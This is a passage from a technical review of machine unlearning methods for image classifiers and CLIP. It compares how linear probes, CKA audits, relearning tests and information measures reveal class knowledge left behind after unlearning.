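| SCRUB | 0.00 | 46.02 | 98.98 | 98.08 |
| Boundary Shrink | 13.55 | 49.38 | 84.27 | 85.19 |
| UNSIR | 0.00 | 54.18 | 27.55 | 23.91 |
| SSD | 0.00 | 70.24 | 97.39 | 97.37 |
| Amnesiac | 0.00 | 74.68 | 97.87 | 97.45 |
| POUR-D | 0.02 | 70.24 | 96.90 | 96.50 |
| POUR-P | 0.00 | 83.38 | 98.36 | 98.10 |

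The forgotten class is almost certainly airplane, which the paper names in a plot of the same features. Accuracy on this class was very probably measured on training images. The paper defines its forget set as part of the training data, and every probe accuracy for the class is a multiple of 0.02%, or one image in 5,000. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class but only 1,000 test images, which would give steps of 0.1% in a single run.

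SSD and Amnesiac again have zero accuracy on the forgotten classes at the output, but 70% to 75% under the probe. The two versions of POUR show the same pattern, even though Le and colleagues designed that method to remove features. Boundary Shrink and UNSIR stay closer to the reference, but they damage the retained classes. UNSIR's accuracy on those classes is below 28%, so its modest recovery reflects general damage to the network more than selective forgetting.

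SCRUB's probe accuracy is within a point of the retrained reference, and it keeps the other classes intact. By this measure, it forgets about as well as retraining does. However, the paper finds a difference when it compares features directly using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score from 0 to 1 for how similar two networks' features are on the same images. On the forgotten images, retrained networks score about 0.80 against one another, while SCRUB scores only 0.52 against them, lower than the original network's 0.58. Two backbones can therefore support equally good linear classifiers for a class and still arrange its images quite differently. SCRUB also does not suppress the forgotten class at the output in every setting. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, it still classifies 68% of the forgotten images correctly before its last layer is retrained.

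SCRUB and UNSIR appear in both studies, which allows a rough comparison. SCRUB's probe accuracy is 75% in one and 46% in the other, but each figure is within three points of its own study's retrained reference. The raw percentages evidently depend on the images, the probe and the starting weights (here pretrained on CIFAR-100), so they can't be compared directly between papers.

UNSIR's raw scores are also hard to compare, because the two versions used very different settings. Gao and colleagues ran its damaging phase at a learning rate of 0.00005, while *Erased, but Not Gone* used 0.02, which is 400 times higher. At the lower rate, the model kept 92% accuracy on the retained classes. Readers therefore need the settings as well as the method's name to judge what happened to the backbone.

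### Binary probes in vertical federated learning

In vertical federated learning, several parties hold different features of the same records and train a model together without pooling their data. For example, one hospital might hold a patient's scans and another the laboratory results. Each party runs its own encoder and sends the feature vector to the party that holds the labels and runs the final classifier. At least that party therefore already has the features and labels needed to train a probe.

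*Do Vision Models Truly Forget?* tests unlearning in this arrangement on seven datasets, splitting the input equally between two parties and using a ResNet-18 for the images. Its binary probe is a logistic regression, whose scores should be compared with the 50% that guessing would get when the two groups are equal in size.

The method that matters most here is Boundary Unlearning, the family to which Boundary Shrink belongs, because it reached zero at the output on several datasets without destroying the model entirely:

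| Dataset | Output forget accuracy | Retain accuracy (reference in brackets) | Binary probe | Binary probe on the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 47.4 (89.7) | 86.8 | 82.8 |
| Brain tumour scans | 0.0 | 72.4 (99.1) | 88.1 | 79.8 |
| COVID-19 chest X-rays | 0.0 | 77.9 (92.8) | 94.7 | 79.2 |

The X-ray result is the most striking, at 15 points above the reference, but the dataset has only about 1,300 images, so the probe could have overfitted. A second experiment in the paper makes this less worrying. In it, the models unlearned a random 5% or 10% of the samples instead of a class, and the probe had to identify those samples. Its accuracy stayed between about 45% and 54% for every method and dataset. An overfitted probe scored on its own training data would have done much better than chance, so the scores probably come from held-out samples. The two groups were probably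 also balanced, since otherwise a probe could score well by always predicting the larger one.

This second experiment also shows a limit of the attack. The linear probe cannot tell from the features whether an image belonged to a random sample, even when the model has never properly unlearned anything. It can detect membership in a class because images in a class look alike.

More unlearning did not stop the probe from recovering the forgotten classes. On the X-rays, the probe reached 95.4% after one pass of Boundary Unlearning and the same after twenty, while accuracy on the retained classes fell from 89.3% to 68.2%. On CIFAR-10, the probe's accuracy fell from 87.7% to 83.9%, but by then accuracy on the retained classes had dropped to 21.8%. Splitting the features among eight parties instead of two made only a small difference, and the probe still reached 84.6% on CIFAR-10.

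Replacing the logistic regression with a small nonlinear network did not improve accuracy for Boundary Unlearning on CIFAR-10. The network scored 87.1%, and the linear probe scored 88.1% in the same comparison. The forgotten class therefore seems to be mostly linearly separable in these features.

Some of the paper's highest probe accuracies deserve less weight. Fine-tuning and SSD both exceed 96% on the X-rays under the probe, but these two networks still classified more than 90% of the images from the class they were meant to forget correctly at the output. They had not forgotten the class, so their probe results are not evidence of concealed class structure. That evidence comes mainly from Boundary Unlearning and, to a lesser extent, from Amnesiac, whose accuracy on the X-rays was 24% at the output and 93% under the probe.

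### Image-text models

CLIP, a widely used image-text model, has no fixed head. It consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained so that an image and its caption receive similar feature vectors. To classify an image, one writes a sentence for each class, such as "a picture of a dog", and picks the sentence whose vector tₖ is most similar to the image's:

score for class k = sim( φ(x), tₖ )

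where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For feature vectors of length one, this is a linear head whose rows are the text vectors. The text encoder writes the head, so a model can lose a class if the text vector for "dog" stops pointing towards the images of dogs. This would be the image-text version of feature-classifier misalignment.

Pujol Vidal, Nasrollahi and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning in Hyperbolic vs. Euclidean Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, used Alignment Calibration to remove the concept of dogs from a CLIP model. The method's loss includes a term that lowers the similarity between dog images and their captions. At one setting, accuracy on CIFAR-10's dog images fell from 66.4% to 21.2%, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 59.4% to 58.7%. Part of the drop on dogs would have happened without unlearning, since ordinary further training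 on all the data lowered dog accuracy to 48.1%.

Pujol Vidal and colleagues applied an adapted version of the method to MERU, a related model that places images and text in hyperbolic space, a curved space whose volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. MERU's accuracy on dogs fell from 94.6% to zero. From these results and plots of the feature vectors, they conclude that unlearning reorganises the hierarchy of concepts in MERU but only cuts the connection between images and text in CLIP.

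If that is right, a probe on CLIP's image features should recover dogs easily. Their definition of unlearning permits this. One could meet it by leaving the image encoder alone and reversing the text vector of every dog caption, from t to −t. Dog images and dog captions would then become strongly dissimilar, while all other pairs would keep their similarity. Because the image features would not change, a probe trained on labelled images would perform exactly as it did before unlearning.

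Alignment Calibration does not necessarily work this way, because changes to either encoder can lower its loss. Accuracy with text prompts cannot distinguish the two cases, since it measures only how well images and text match. Plots of the feature vectors are weak evidence at best because they reduce hundreds of dimensions to two. It is therefore plausible that CLIP's image features remain separable after unlearning, but confirming this would require a linear probe trained with labels on the image encoder alone.

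## Comparison with networks retrained without the class

A linear probe can recognize a class even in a network that was never trained on it. To measure failed unlearning, researchers therefore need to subtract the accuracy that the same probe reaches on a network retrained without the class. This is difficult because that accuracy varies widely between studies, and researchers disagree about whether retraining is the right standard.

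### Why a network can separate a class it never saw

Gao and colleagues attribute the reference's 77% on an unseen CIFAR-10 class mainly to transfer, meaning that features a network learns for some classes also help with others. A network that can tell birds from ships and trucks probably responds to things like sky, wings and metal surfaces. Airplanes would produce their own combination of these responses, which the probe only has to learn from the labelled images.

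A probe can also succeed without any features that suit the new class. Suppose the nine retained classes have collapsed to means μ₁, …, μ₉ of length one that add up to zero, and images of the unseen class land near the common centre, where no retained class scores well. Use the nine means as the head's rows, and add a tenth row of zeros with an offset of ½. The head then chooses the new class exactly when

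μⱼ·φ(x) < ½ for every retained class j

At the centre, all nine scores are zero, so the probe predicts the new class. At the mean of a retained class, that class scores 1 and the probe still predicts it. The tenth label therefore works as "none of the above", and the probe also assigns it to any retained image that the network is unsure about. These errors may account for part of the reference's four-point drop in retain accuracy under the probe.

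The results for several forgotten classes show that the features carry a good deal of information about classes the network never saw. If the features only marked an image as unfamiliar, the probe could not tell one unseen class from another, and its average accuracy over three of them could not exceed one third. The reference reaches 67% on three unseen CIFAR-10 classes. It reaches 61% on ten unseen CIFAR-100 classes, where the limit would be 10%, and 30% on twenty unseen Tiny-ImageNet classes, where the limit would be 5%.

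### Excess recovery

Excess recovery is the probe forget accuracy of the unlearned network minus that of the retrained reference. A negative value means the class is harder to separate in the unlearned network than in one that never learned it. The table below gives excess recovery in percentage points, calculated from Gao and colleagues' results on ResNets.

| Network | CIFAR-10, 1 class | CIFAR-10, 3 classes | CIFAR-100, 1 class | CIFAR-100, 10 classes | Tiny-ImageNet, 1 class | Tiny-ImageNet, 20 classes |
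|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +16.7 | +26.7 | −10.2 | +15.0 | +14.4 | +35.7 |
| Fine-tuning | +12.4 | +23.1 | −11.4 | +13.6 | +9.6 | +33.5 |
| Random Label | +15.1 | +22.9 | −6.2 | +11.1 | +11.6 | +27.5 |
| SalUn | +15.2 | +22.3 | −7.4 | +11.7 | +9.2 | +26.2 |
| UNSIR | +7.9 | +3.3 | −11.6 | +6.7 | +14.8 | +30.7 |
| SCRUB | −2.6 | +10.9 | −12.8 | +6.0 | +9.6 | +26.5 |
| NegGrad+ | −10.3 | +6.6 | −18.0 | +1.4 | +11.6 | +24.3 |
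| SVD projection | −15.6 | +16.3 | −18.2 | +13.1 | +14.0 | +33.3 |

The row for the original network shows what an unchanged backbone would score. On one CIFAR-10 class, the original scores 16.7 points above the reference and SalUn scores 15.2 points above it, so SalUn has removed very little of what training on the class added. SCRUB's difference of −2.6 points is indistinguishable from zero because its standard error is about 3 points, estimated from the spread between classes and treating the averages as independent. The differences for NegGrad+ and SVD projection are about five and eight times their standard errors.

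Ten of the 42 results for unlearning methods are below the reference, all of them from forgetting a single class. Gao and colleagues call such cases rare and give NegGrad+ on one CIFAR-10 class as an example, but about one in four is not rare. They are right that the reference usually scores lower. Seven of the ten come from the single CIFAR-100 class, where every method is below the reference. Only 3 of the other 35 results are below it, so their description fits the rest of the results well.

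The result for the single CIFAR-100 class is strange, because even the original network is 10 points below the reference. Taken literally, this would mean that deleting the class's row from the head and changing nothing else beats retraining. Some of the gap may be noise, since 10 points is less than two standard errors with so few test images.

The rest may come from the position of the probe's boundaries. Hui and colleagues found that in the original network, training images cluster closely around their class means and new images scatter more widely. In the reference network, the forgotten class's training images scatter as widely as its test images, because the network was trained on neither, while the retained classes' training images stay close to their means. A probe would then give the forgotten class a large region, and new images of retained classes would sometimes fall into it.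 Consistent with this, when the probe replaces the network's own head, the number of retained-class test images classified correctly falls by about 190 of 9,900 for the reference and by about 8 for the original. This explanation is a conjecture, and testing it would require counting how many retained-class images receive the forgotten label.

With several forgotten classes, the excess is positive for every method. As the number of forgotten CIFAR-100 classes rises from one to ten, the original network's probe accuracy hardly changes, but the reference's falls from 85% to 61%. The probe must tell apart more unseen classes, and the reference network has fewer related classes to learn from. Each group of ten consists of two whole CIFAR-100 superclasses, so a network retrained without bears is also retrained without lions, tigers and wolves. Excess recovery is more informative in this setting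 because the gap between the original and the reference is larger.

Whether an unlearned model scores above or below the retrained reference can also depend on the classifier. On one CIFAR-10 class, replacing the probe with nearest-class-centre accuracy moves SCRUB and NegGrad+ from below the reference to 8 and 5 points above it. On one Tiny-ImageNet class, the same change moves all seven methods from above the reference to below it. A small difference under one classifier is therefore weak evidence in either direction.

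### Why two studies put the reference at 77% and 45%

For a ResNet-18 retrained without one CIFAR-10 class, Gao and colleagues report a probe forget accuracy of 77.35%, while *Erased, but Not Gone* reports 45.14%. The studies differ in at least five ways. The last column shows which way each difference would be expected to move the 45% figure relative to the 77% one.

| | Gao and colleagues | *Erased, but Not Gone* | Expected effect |
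|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Random | Pretrained on CIFAR-100 for 30 passes | Higher |
| Retraining | 200 passes | Up to 50 passes | Unclear |
| Forgotten class | Average over all ten | One, almost certainly airplane | At most 13 points lower |
| Images scored | Test images | Very probably training images | Higher |
| Probe training | Not stated | Ten passes at a learning rate of 0.001 | Lower, by an unknown amount |

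The settings in the middle columns come from the two papers, except for the two inferences marked as probable. The last column is reasoning, and no experiment has separated the effects.

The choice of class can explain only part of the gap. Gao and colleagues find a standard deviation of 4.55 points across the ten classes. None of ten numbers can be more than 9/√10, or about 2.85, standard deviations from their mean. So even the hardest class must have scored at least 64%, which leaves 19 points of the gap unexplained.

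Pretraining should widen the gap instead of closing it, because features learned from a hundred other classes ought to help with an unseen one. Scoring the training images should also widen it. The reference's backbone never saw the forgotten class's images, but the probe was fitted to them and should do at least as well on them as on new ones.

The most likely remaining explanation is that the probe was trained only briefly. The retained classes form tight, well-separated clusters that a new head can learn in a few passes. An unseen class is more scattered and overlaps with others, so separating it takes larger weights and more steps. If training stops early, the head would do well on the retained classes and poorly on the unseen one, as *Erased, but Not Gone* reports, with 98% on the retained classes. The original network also forms a tight cluster for airplanes, and its probe reaches 98%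 on them in the same ten passes.

If this is right, the excess recovery in that study is partly due to the probe's settings. The excess is 0.9 points for SCRUB, 25.1 for SSD and 29.5 for Amnesiac, while the original network is 53.1 points above the reference. Longer training would probably raise the reference most and so reduce these gaps. Running the same probe until its loss stops falling would settle the question and take little compute.

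### An audit against ten retrained networks

The CKA scores on which SCRUB falls short of retraining come from a wider audit in *Erased, but Not Gone*. To compute CKA, let X hold the feature vectors of n images in one network, with one row per image and each column shifted so that its average is zero, and let Y hold those of the same images in another network. Then

CKA(X, Y) = ⟨XXᵀ, YYᵀ⟩ / ( ‖XXᵀ‖ ‖YYᵀ‖ )

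Each entry of XXᵀ is the inner product of two images' features, so the matrix describes how the images are arranged relative to one another. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two matrices. It does not change if the features are rotated or all multiplied by the same number, which is useful because two training runs can produce the same arrangement in different coordinates.

Retrained networks differ from one another, so the paper retrains ten with different seeds and compares them in pairs to find the normal range of each measure. It then resamples the ten networks 10,000 times and counts how often an unlearned network falls outside the range. A rate of at least 95% counts as a detected mismatch, a rate of at most 5% as no detected mismatch, and anything between as inconclusive. Falling inside the range does not show that a network has forgotten the class.

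The audit also compares how unlearning and retraining move the average feature vector of a set of images. It subtracts the average in the original network from the average in the unlearned network, and does the same for a retrained network. The cosine of the angle between the two differences is 1 if unlearning and retraining move the average in the same direction.

| Measure | Range among retrained networks | Held-out retrained network | SCRUB | POUR-P |
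|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKA, forgotten images | 0.777 to 0.836 | 0.800 | 0.517 | 0.627 |
| CKA, retained images | 0.914 to 0.936 | 0.926 | 0.819 | 0.915 |
| Direction of movement, forgotten images | 0.934 to 0.960 | 0.956 | 0.925 | 0.816 |
| Direction of movement, retained images | 0.439 to 0.654 | 0.543 | −0.280 | 0.401 |

Two further measures are based on splitting the features of the forgotten images into a component along the direction in which retraining moves them and a perpendicular component. CKA between retrained networks ranges from 0.654 to 0.793 for the first component and from 0.767 to 0.835 for the second.

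The audit tests seven methods on six measures, giving 42 verdicts. Forty are detected mismatches, and the other two, both for POUR-P on the retained images, are inconclusive. To check for false alarms, the audit also tests an eleventh network, retrained in the same way as the other ten but held out from them. It shows no mismatch on five measures and an inconclusive result on the sixth, which is reassuring, although one network is a small sample.

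SCRUB nearly matches the retrained reference under the probe. On the forgotten images, its average features move about as far as under retraining and in nearly the same direction. On the retained images, they move more than four times as far and partly in the opposite direction, but SCRUB still classifies 99% of those images correctly.

The probe and CKA results don't contradict each other here, because the two measures respond to different changes. Multiplying all feature vectors by an invertible matrix usually changes CKA but leaves the best linear head's accuracy unchanged, since the head can undo the multiplication. CKA can also stay the same while probe accuracy changes, because CKA on the forgotten images alone compares their arrangement within the class and ignores where the class lies relative to the others. Adding the same vector z to the features of every forgotten image, as in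 the paper's proof that equal outputs can hide different features, leaves this CKA at exactly 1, but a long enough z makes the class perfectly separable. The measure of movement can detect such a shift, which is a good reason to include it.

A low CKA score shows that an unlearned network differs from a retrained one, but the difference need not contain any information about the forgotten class. UNSIR scores 0.017 on the forgotten images because it has damaged the whole network. Amnesiac scores only 0.087, far below the original network's 0.580, and the probe still recovers 75% of its forgotten images. The unlearned networks look closer to the held-out network under SVCCA, an older measure that first reduces the features to their main directions, than they do under CKA. *Erased, but Not Gone* prefers CKA because it matches independently trained networks more reliably.

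### Relearning from five images

To test whether these differences matter in practice, *Erased, but Not Gone* trains the networks further on five images of the forgotten class. It counts the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on the class's test images and records accuracy on the retained classes at that point.

| Network | Runs that reached 90% | Passes needed | Retain accuracy at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
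| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44 to 48 | 36% to 58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25 to 35 | 79% to 83% |
| POUR-D | 2 of 3 | 15 to 16 | 77% to 78% |
| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4 to 5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

SSD and POUR-D recover the class sooner than any retrained network, and with much less damage to the other classes. This is better evidence of leftover knowledge than the probe alone, because the retrained networks went through the same procedure with the same number of images. However, each method had only two or three successful runs.

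SCRUB needs the fewest passes, but its result means little because its networks appear to have ended up close to calling every image an airplane, which gives 100% accuracy on airplanes and 0% on everything else. The retrained networks may also have shifted partly toward labeling everything an airplane, given how much accuracy they lost on the retained classes. A threshold that also required good accuracy on those classes would be harder to pass this way.

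Amnesiac never reached the threshold within the allowed number of passes, although the probe recovers more from it than from SSD. The probe trains only the head, on 5,000 labelled airplane images, whereas this test uses five images and can change the features. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't imply that a class is easy to relearn from a few examples.

### Forgetting a hundred ImageNet classes

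*Are We Truly Forgetting?* makes similar comparisons on a larger scale. It removes 100 randomly chosen classes from a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million images, and measures the CKA of each unlearned network with both the original and a retrained network. Every method leaves the features closer to those of the original than to those of the retrained network. Gradient ascent, Random Label and SalUn produce features with very low similarity to both, and plots of these features show the forgotten classes scattered across all the others. For these three methods, being slightly closer to the original is not very informative, because unlearning has disrupted the features generally.

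The comparison is biased towards finding that networks unlearned by the gentler methods resemble the original, because an unlearned network begins with the original's weights while a retrained network begins with random ones. A slightly edited network would resemble its earlier version even if the edit removed exactly the right information. The audit with ten retrained networks avoids this problem by testing whether an unlearned network is as close to retrained networks as they are to one another.

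The paper's other measure is how well the features work on new datasets, including 200 species of birds and 65 kinds of household and office objects. It gives each test image the label most common among its five nearest neighbours in feature space, and compares the resulting accuracy with that of the retrained network. The score for features multiplies the two measures:

(1 − difference in nearest-neighbour accuracy) × CKA with the retrained network

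A perfect match scores 1. Unlike a linear probe, this measure requires no training, although its nearest-neighbour part still needs labels for the new datasets. A method that made the features worse than the retrained network's would score lower here, even though it would do well on probe forget accuracy.

The paper also criticizes removing classes at random, because similar knowledge can survive through the classes that remain. An ImageNet model that loses a few kinds of bird still learns about birds from the others. The proposed alternative is to remove the 100 classes most similar to those in one of the new datasets, so that a retrained network would have noticeably different features for that dataset. This addresses the same difficulty that arose with the single CIFAR-100 class, where the reference's features were so good that there was nothing left to measure.

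### Should unlearning match retraining?

Excess recovery treats the retrained network as the target. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, argue that researchers use one word for two goals. Untraining removes the effect of the particular examples in the forget set, while unlearning removes the whole concept that they represent. Write A(D) for the random result of training on dataset D, S for the forget set, and S_full for all the training examples of the concept. Then

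untraining should match A(D without S)

unlearning should match A(D without S_full)

where matching means that the two distributions over networks are indistinguishable. In their illustration, the forget set consists of one star and two circles. A network retrained without these three still recognises the circles, because it has learned from others like them, but it gets the star wrong because few other stars remain. Unlearning "circles and stars" would require removing the influence of every circle and star in the data.

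Triantafillou and colleagues note that untraining a set of examples and unlearning a concept are the same goal when the forget set contains every training example of the concept. This is usually the case in class unlearning, so both goals call for the same retrained reference, and a probe forget accuracy of 77% is acceptable under either if the reference also scores 77%. The goals differ if the network was also trained on the class elsewhere, as the vision transformers were during ImageNet pretraining. Fine-tuning without the class then gives the right reference for untraining the class's fine-tuning images, but a reference for unlearning the concept would require repeating the pretraining without the class.

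Gao and colleagues ask for more than either definition requires. They think the reference's transferable features leave room for methods to do better than retraining, and they judge methods chiefly by how low the probe's accuracy on the forgotten class falls while accuracy on the retained classes is preserved. By that standard, NegGrad+ improves on retraining for one CIFAR-10 class, where its probe accuracy is 10 points below the reference's. If the aim is to match retraining, the same gap is a failure, because the bound that Golatkar and colleagues proved applies to differences in both directions. Unusually low probe accuracy on airplanes may even reveal that someone removed that class.

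The right standard depends on why the class is being removed. Someone who asks for their photographs to be deleted wants the network to be as if it had never been trained on them, and a retrained network meets that request exactly. If the aim is to stop anyone from using the network to recognise something, an unlearned network that is easy to adapt fails, even if a retrained network would be just as easy to adapt. Triantafillou and colleagues similarly distinguish deleting a user's data, which they class as untraining, from removing dangerous behaviour, which they class as unlearning. Neither definition guarantees that the class will be unrecoverable.

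The stricter standard is also hard to meet without harming the retained classes. A backbone would have to give airplanes and birds the same distribution of features to make them inseparable. No head could then separate them, and any head's accuracies on the two classes would sum to at most 100%. But the features that distinguish an airplane from a bird may also distinguish a ship from a bird, and those are still needed to classify the retained classes. Gao and colleagues expect such a trade-off but leave its size as an open question.

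Matching a retrained model is also difficult. Yu, He and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, study models trained on several datasets in sequence. They ask whether a local unlearning method, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set, can make two models trained on the same datasets in different orders match the predictions of a single retrained model.

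Their proof uses linear regression with more parameters than data points. Let θ and θ′ be the weights of the two models, and let X hold the k forgotten inputs and y their targets. One step of gradient ascent with step size η changes θ to

θ + (2η/k) Xᵀ(Xθ − y)

and does the same to θ′. When one subtracts the two updates, y cancels, so after t steps the difference between the models is

(I + M)ᵗ (θ − θ′), with M = (2η/k) XᵀX

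This difference grows exponentially in the directions that the forgotten inputs span. With a step size of 0.05 and one forgotten example whose only input is 1, it grows by 10% per step and is more than a hundred times as large after 50 steps. Two models whose predictions are far apart cannot both be close to the same retrained model.

The theorem alone is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Gradient ascent on a squared loss also makes the errors on the forgotten data grow exponentially, so any model will move away from the retrained one if the ascent runs long enough, whatever the model's history. The order of training matters in practice only if it affects the first few steps, before anyone would stop.

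Yu and colleagues tested this on language models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on the same four datasets in four different orders, then unlearned one of them, a set of safety examples in which the model refuses requests. On a Llama model with one billion parameters, one pass of gradient ascent lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 5.3 to 7.9 when the safety data came first, second or third, but by only 0.2 when it came last. Recently learned data were the slowest to disappear in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and unlearning method. The training order therefore has a large effect early in unlearning, at least in language models.

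It is unclear how far this result applies to image classifiers. Yu and colleagues exclude methods that use retained data, including fine-tuning, NegGrad+, SCRUB and UNSIR. A network trained on all its classes together, in shuffled order, also has no sequence of stages to vary. The result is more relevant to gradient ascent on networks with a pretraining stage, such as the vision transformers. For those networks, a fair reference must go through the same training stages in the same order as the original.

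## Experiments that control which layers unlearning changes

Output accuracy on a class can fall because the head, the features, or both changed. Comparing finished networks only partly separates these causes. A more direct approach is to freeze some layers, run an unlearning method on the others, and check whether the method still works.

### Unlearning with only the head

Gao and colleagues ran each of their seven methods a second time with the backbone frozen. The table compares the two versions for one forgotten class. Each cell gives output accuracy in percent, first on the forgotten class and then on the retained classes.

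| Method | CIFAR-10, whole network | CIFAR-10, head only | CIFAR-100, whole network | CIFAR-100, head only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 47.67 / 94.26 | 0.00 / 93.20 | 53.20 / 74.08 | 0.00 / 73.29 |
| NegGrad+ | 0.00 / 92.85 | 0.00 / 93.08 | 0.00 / 69.90 | 0.00 / 73.28 |
| Random Label | 0.00 / 92.93 | 0.00 / 93.39 | 0.00 / 72.33 | 0.20 / 73.87 |
| SalUn | 0.00 / 93.19 | 0.00 / 93.38 | 0.00 / 72.96 | 1.00 / 73.93 |
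| SCRUB | 0.00 / 91.37 | 0.00 / 93.12 | 0.20 / 73.67 | 5.00 / 74.01 |
| UNSIR | 0.48 / 91.84 | 0.00 / 94.48 | 3.80 / 73.77 | 0.00 / 74.64 |
| SVD projection | 0.00 / 92.02 | 0.01 / 93.53 | 0.00 / 71.09 | 2.60 / 73.47 |

On CIFAR-10, every head-only version stops predicting the forgotten class and keeps at least 93% accuracy on the others. For every method except fine-tuning, this accuracy is higher than when the whole network can change. Results are more mixed when the methods must forget ten CIFAR-100 classes at once. Head-only NegGrad+ keeps 67% accuracy on the retained classes, against 71% for the whole-network version, and SVD projection fails to suppress the forgotten classes in either version.

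The head-only networks still have the original features, so a probe would reach about 94% on the forgotten CIFAR-10 class in all of them. The two NegGrad+ networks both score zero on the forgotten class and about 93% on the rest, but a probe reaches 67% on the forgotten class in the whole-network version and would reach about 94% in the head-only version. Changing the backbone made the class much harder to separate, but output accuracy doesn't reflect this.

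Oddly, fine-tuning makes the model forget the class completely when it changes just the head, but only halfway otherwise. None of the retained images belong to the missing class, so each step lowers that class's offset in the head. Once the offset is low enough, the model stops predicting the class. The steps are small because the original head already gives the class little probability on other images. The head-only runs may have used a higher learning rate, which could explain the difference.

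Seo, Kim and Han (2024), in *Revisiting Machine Unlearning with Dimensional Alignment*, found the same effect independently. They fine-tuned only the head on a small sample of retained images, which brought output forget accuracy to zero on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the success rate of membership inference on the forgotten images also fell from 0.91 for the original network to 0.00, compared with 0.37 for the retrained reference. Seo and colleagues count this as beating the reference, but if the aim is to match the reference, the difference could have exposed that only the head had changed. This would have been harder to spot on Tiny-ImageNet, where the success rate was 0.18 against the reference's 0.14.

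*An Information Theoretic Evaluation Metric For Strong Unlearning* (Jeon, Jeung and colleagues, 2024) targets the outputs more precisely with "head distillation". This method sets the forgotten class's score in the original network's output to minus infinity and trains the head to reproduce the resulting probabilities. Hiding the class would give the same probabilities, so the head learns to imitate a network with that class's row deleted. On CIFAR-10 this took 6.2 seconds, while the five unlearning methods in the comparison took roughly 30 to 60 times as long. It still came closest to the retrained reference on membership inference and second closest on Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two networks' output probabilities are. These more detailed output tests, like accuracy, can therefore miss that only the head has changed.

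### Misalignment when the whole network can change

Head-only runs show what is sufficient to pass output tests, but an unrestricted method might do something else. To find out, Gao and colleagues measured how well the head's row for each class still matches that class's mean feature vector. With μ_G for the average of all the class means, their measure for class k is

‖ wₖ/‖wₖ‖ − (μₖ − μ_G)/‖μₖ − μ_G‖ ‖

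The distance is 0 when the row and the centred mean point in the same direction, about 1.41 when they are at right angles, and 2 when they are opposite, as in the idealised NegGrad solution. Unlearning one CIFAR-10 class clearly increases the distance for that class and leaves it roughly the same for the retained classes.

Gao and colleagues conclude that the methods reach zero accuracy by shifting only the last layer's weights. The measurement doesn't establish this, because the distance also grows if the row stays fixed and the class mean moves. Comparing the new row with the old mean, and the old row with the new mean, would show which had moved. The measure can also miss forgetting caused by a lower offset, which leaves the row perfectly aligned.

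The learning curve for Random Label has a similar limit. Probe and nearest-class-centre accuracy stay high after output accuracy has collapsed, which is good evidence that the class keeps its structure, but not that its features stay in place. Both measures fit a new classifier to the current features, so neither score would fall if all the airplane features moved together to another empty region. Random Label is also among the methods that lower probe accuracy least, so a curve for NegGrad+ would look different.

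### Measuring what the features still contain

Both of the other head-only studies propose measures that such tricks cannot affect. Seo and colleagues first studied the reverse of unlearning by training a ResNet-18 on nine CIFAR-10 classes and then adding the tenth. Images of the tenth class were scattered among the classes they resembled before the network trained on them, and formed their own cluster afterwards. Unlearning should therefore move the forgotten images back into the space that the retained classes occupy.

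Dimensional alignment measures how far this has happened. Let the columns of F_f be the feature vectors of the forgotten images and those of F_r the feature vectors of the retained images. Take the main directions of F_r F_rᵀ, and let P be the projection onto them. Then

DA = ‖F_f F_fᵀ P‖ / ‖F_f F_fᵀ‖

where the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score is 1 if the forgotten features lie entirely within the retained classes' main directions and 0 if they are perpendicular to them. If all forgotten images had the same feature vector, the score would be the cosine of the angle between that vector and the retained space.

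| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Retrained reference | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.73 |

Head-only unlearning cannot change these values, so a network with a new head would stay at 0.34 on CIFAR-10. The gap between the original and the reference is much narrower on Tiny-ImageNet, which makes it harder to tell methods apart.

The score also depends on how many main directions one keeps. Seo and colleagues use the effective rank, a count that gives weak directions less weight. In a perfectly collapsed ten-class network with centred features, the nine retained means span nine directions, but the one pointing towards the forgotten mean is ten times weaker than the others. The effective rank is about 8.3. For the same features, the score is 0 if one keeps eight directions and 1 if one keeps nine. The jump should be less extreme in real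 features, which are neither centred nor fully collapsed, but the effect of the cut-off on the score is worth checking.

Jeon and colleagues use mutual information instead, which is the amount by which knowing the features Z reduces uncertainty about a label Y:

I(Z; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | Z)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If Y is whether an image shows the forgotten class, and one image in ten does, H(Y) is about 0.47 bits. Features can contain anywhere from none of this information, if they are unrelated to Y, to all 0.47 bits, if they fully determine it. The information difference index measures this information at layers inside the network and compares it with that in a retrained network. It could therefore detect information that remains in an earlier layer but no longer reaches the last one.

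In principle, mutual information includes everything that any function could extract from the features. Even an untrained network may preserve nearly all of it, as long as it doesn't map images of different classes to the same point. In practice, an estimator measures only the information it can detect, so the result depends on the estimator's power, much as a probe's accuracy depends on its training.

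Jeon and colleagues found that many recent methods leave substantial information in intermediate layers despite good results on output tests. Head distillation leaves all of it there by construction. In their two-dimensional plots of CIFAR-10 features, the features after Random Label and SalUn look much like the original network's, whereas gradient ascent scatters the forgotten class roughly as retraining does.

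### Choosing which weights may change

SalUn uses a mask to update only the weights with the largest gradients on the forget set. If those weights held the network's knowledge of the class, selecting them should help to remove it. Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They compared SalUn's mask, which lets half of the weights change, with a random mask of the same size and with no mask. All three conditions used the same starting network, loss, learning rate and ten passes of training. They repeated every comparison for ten classes and three random seeds.

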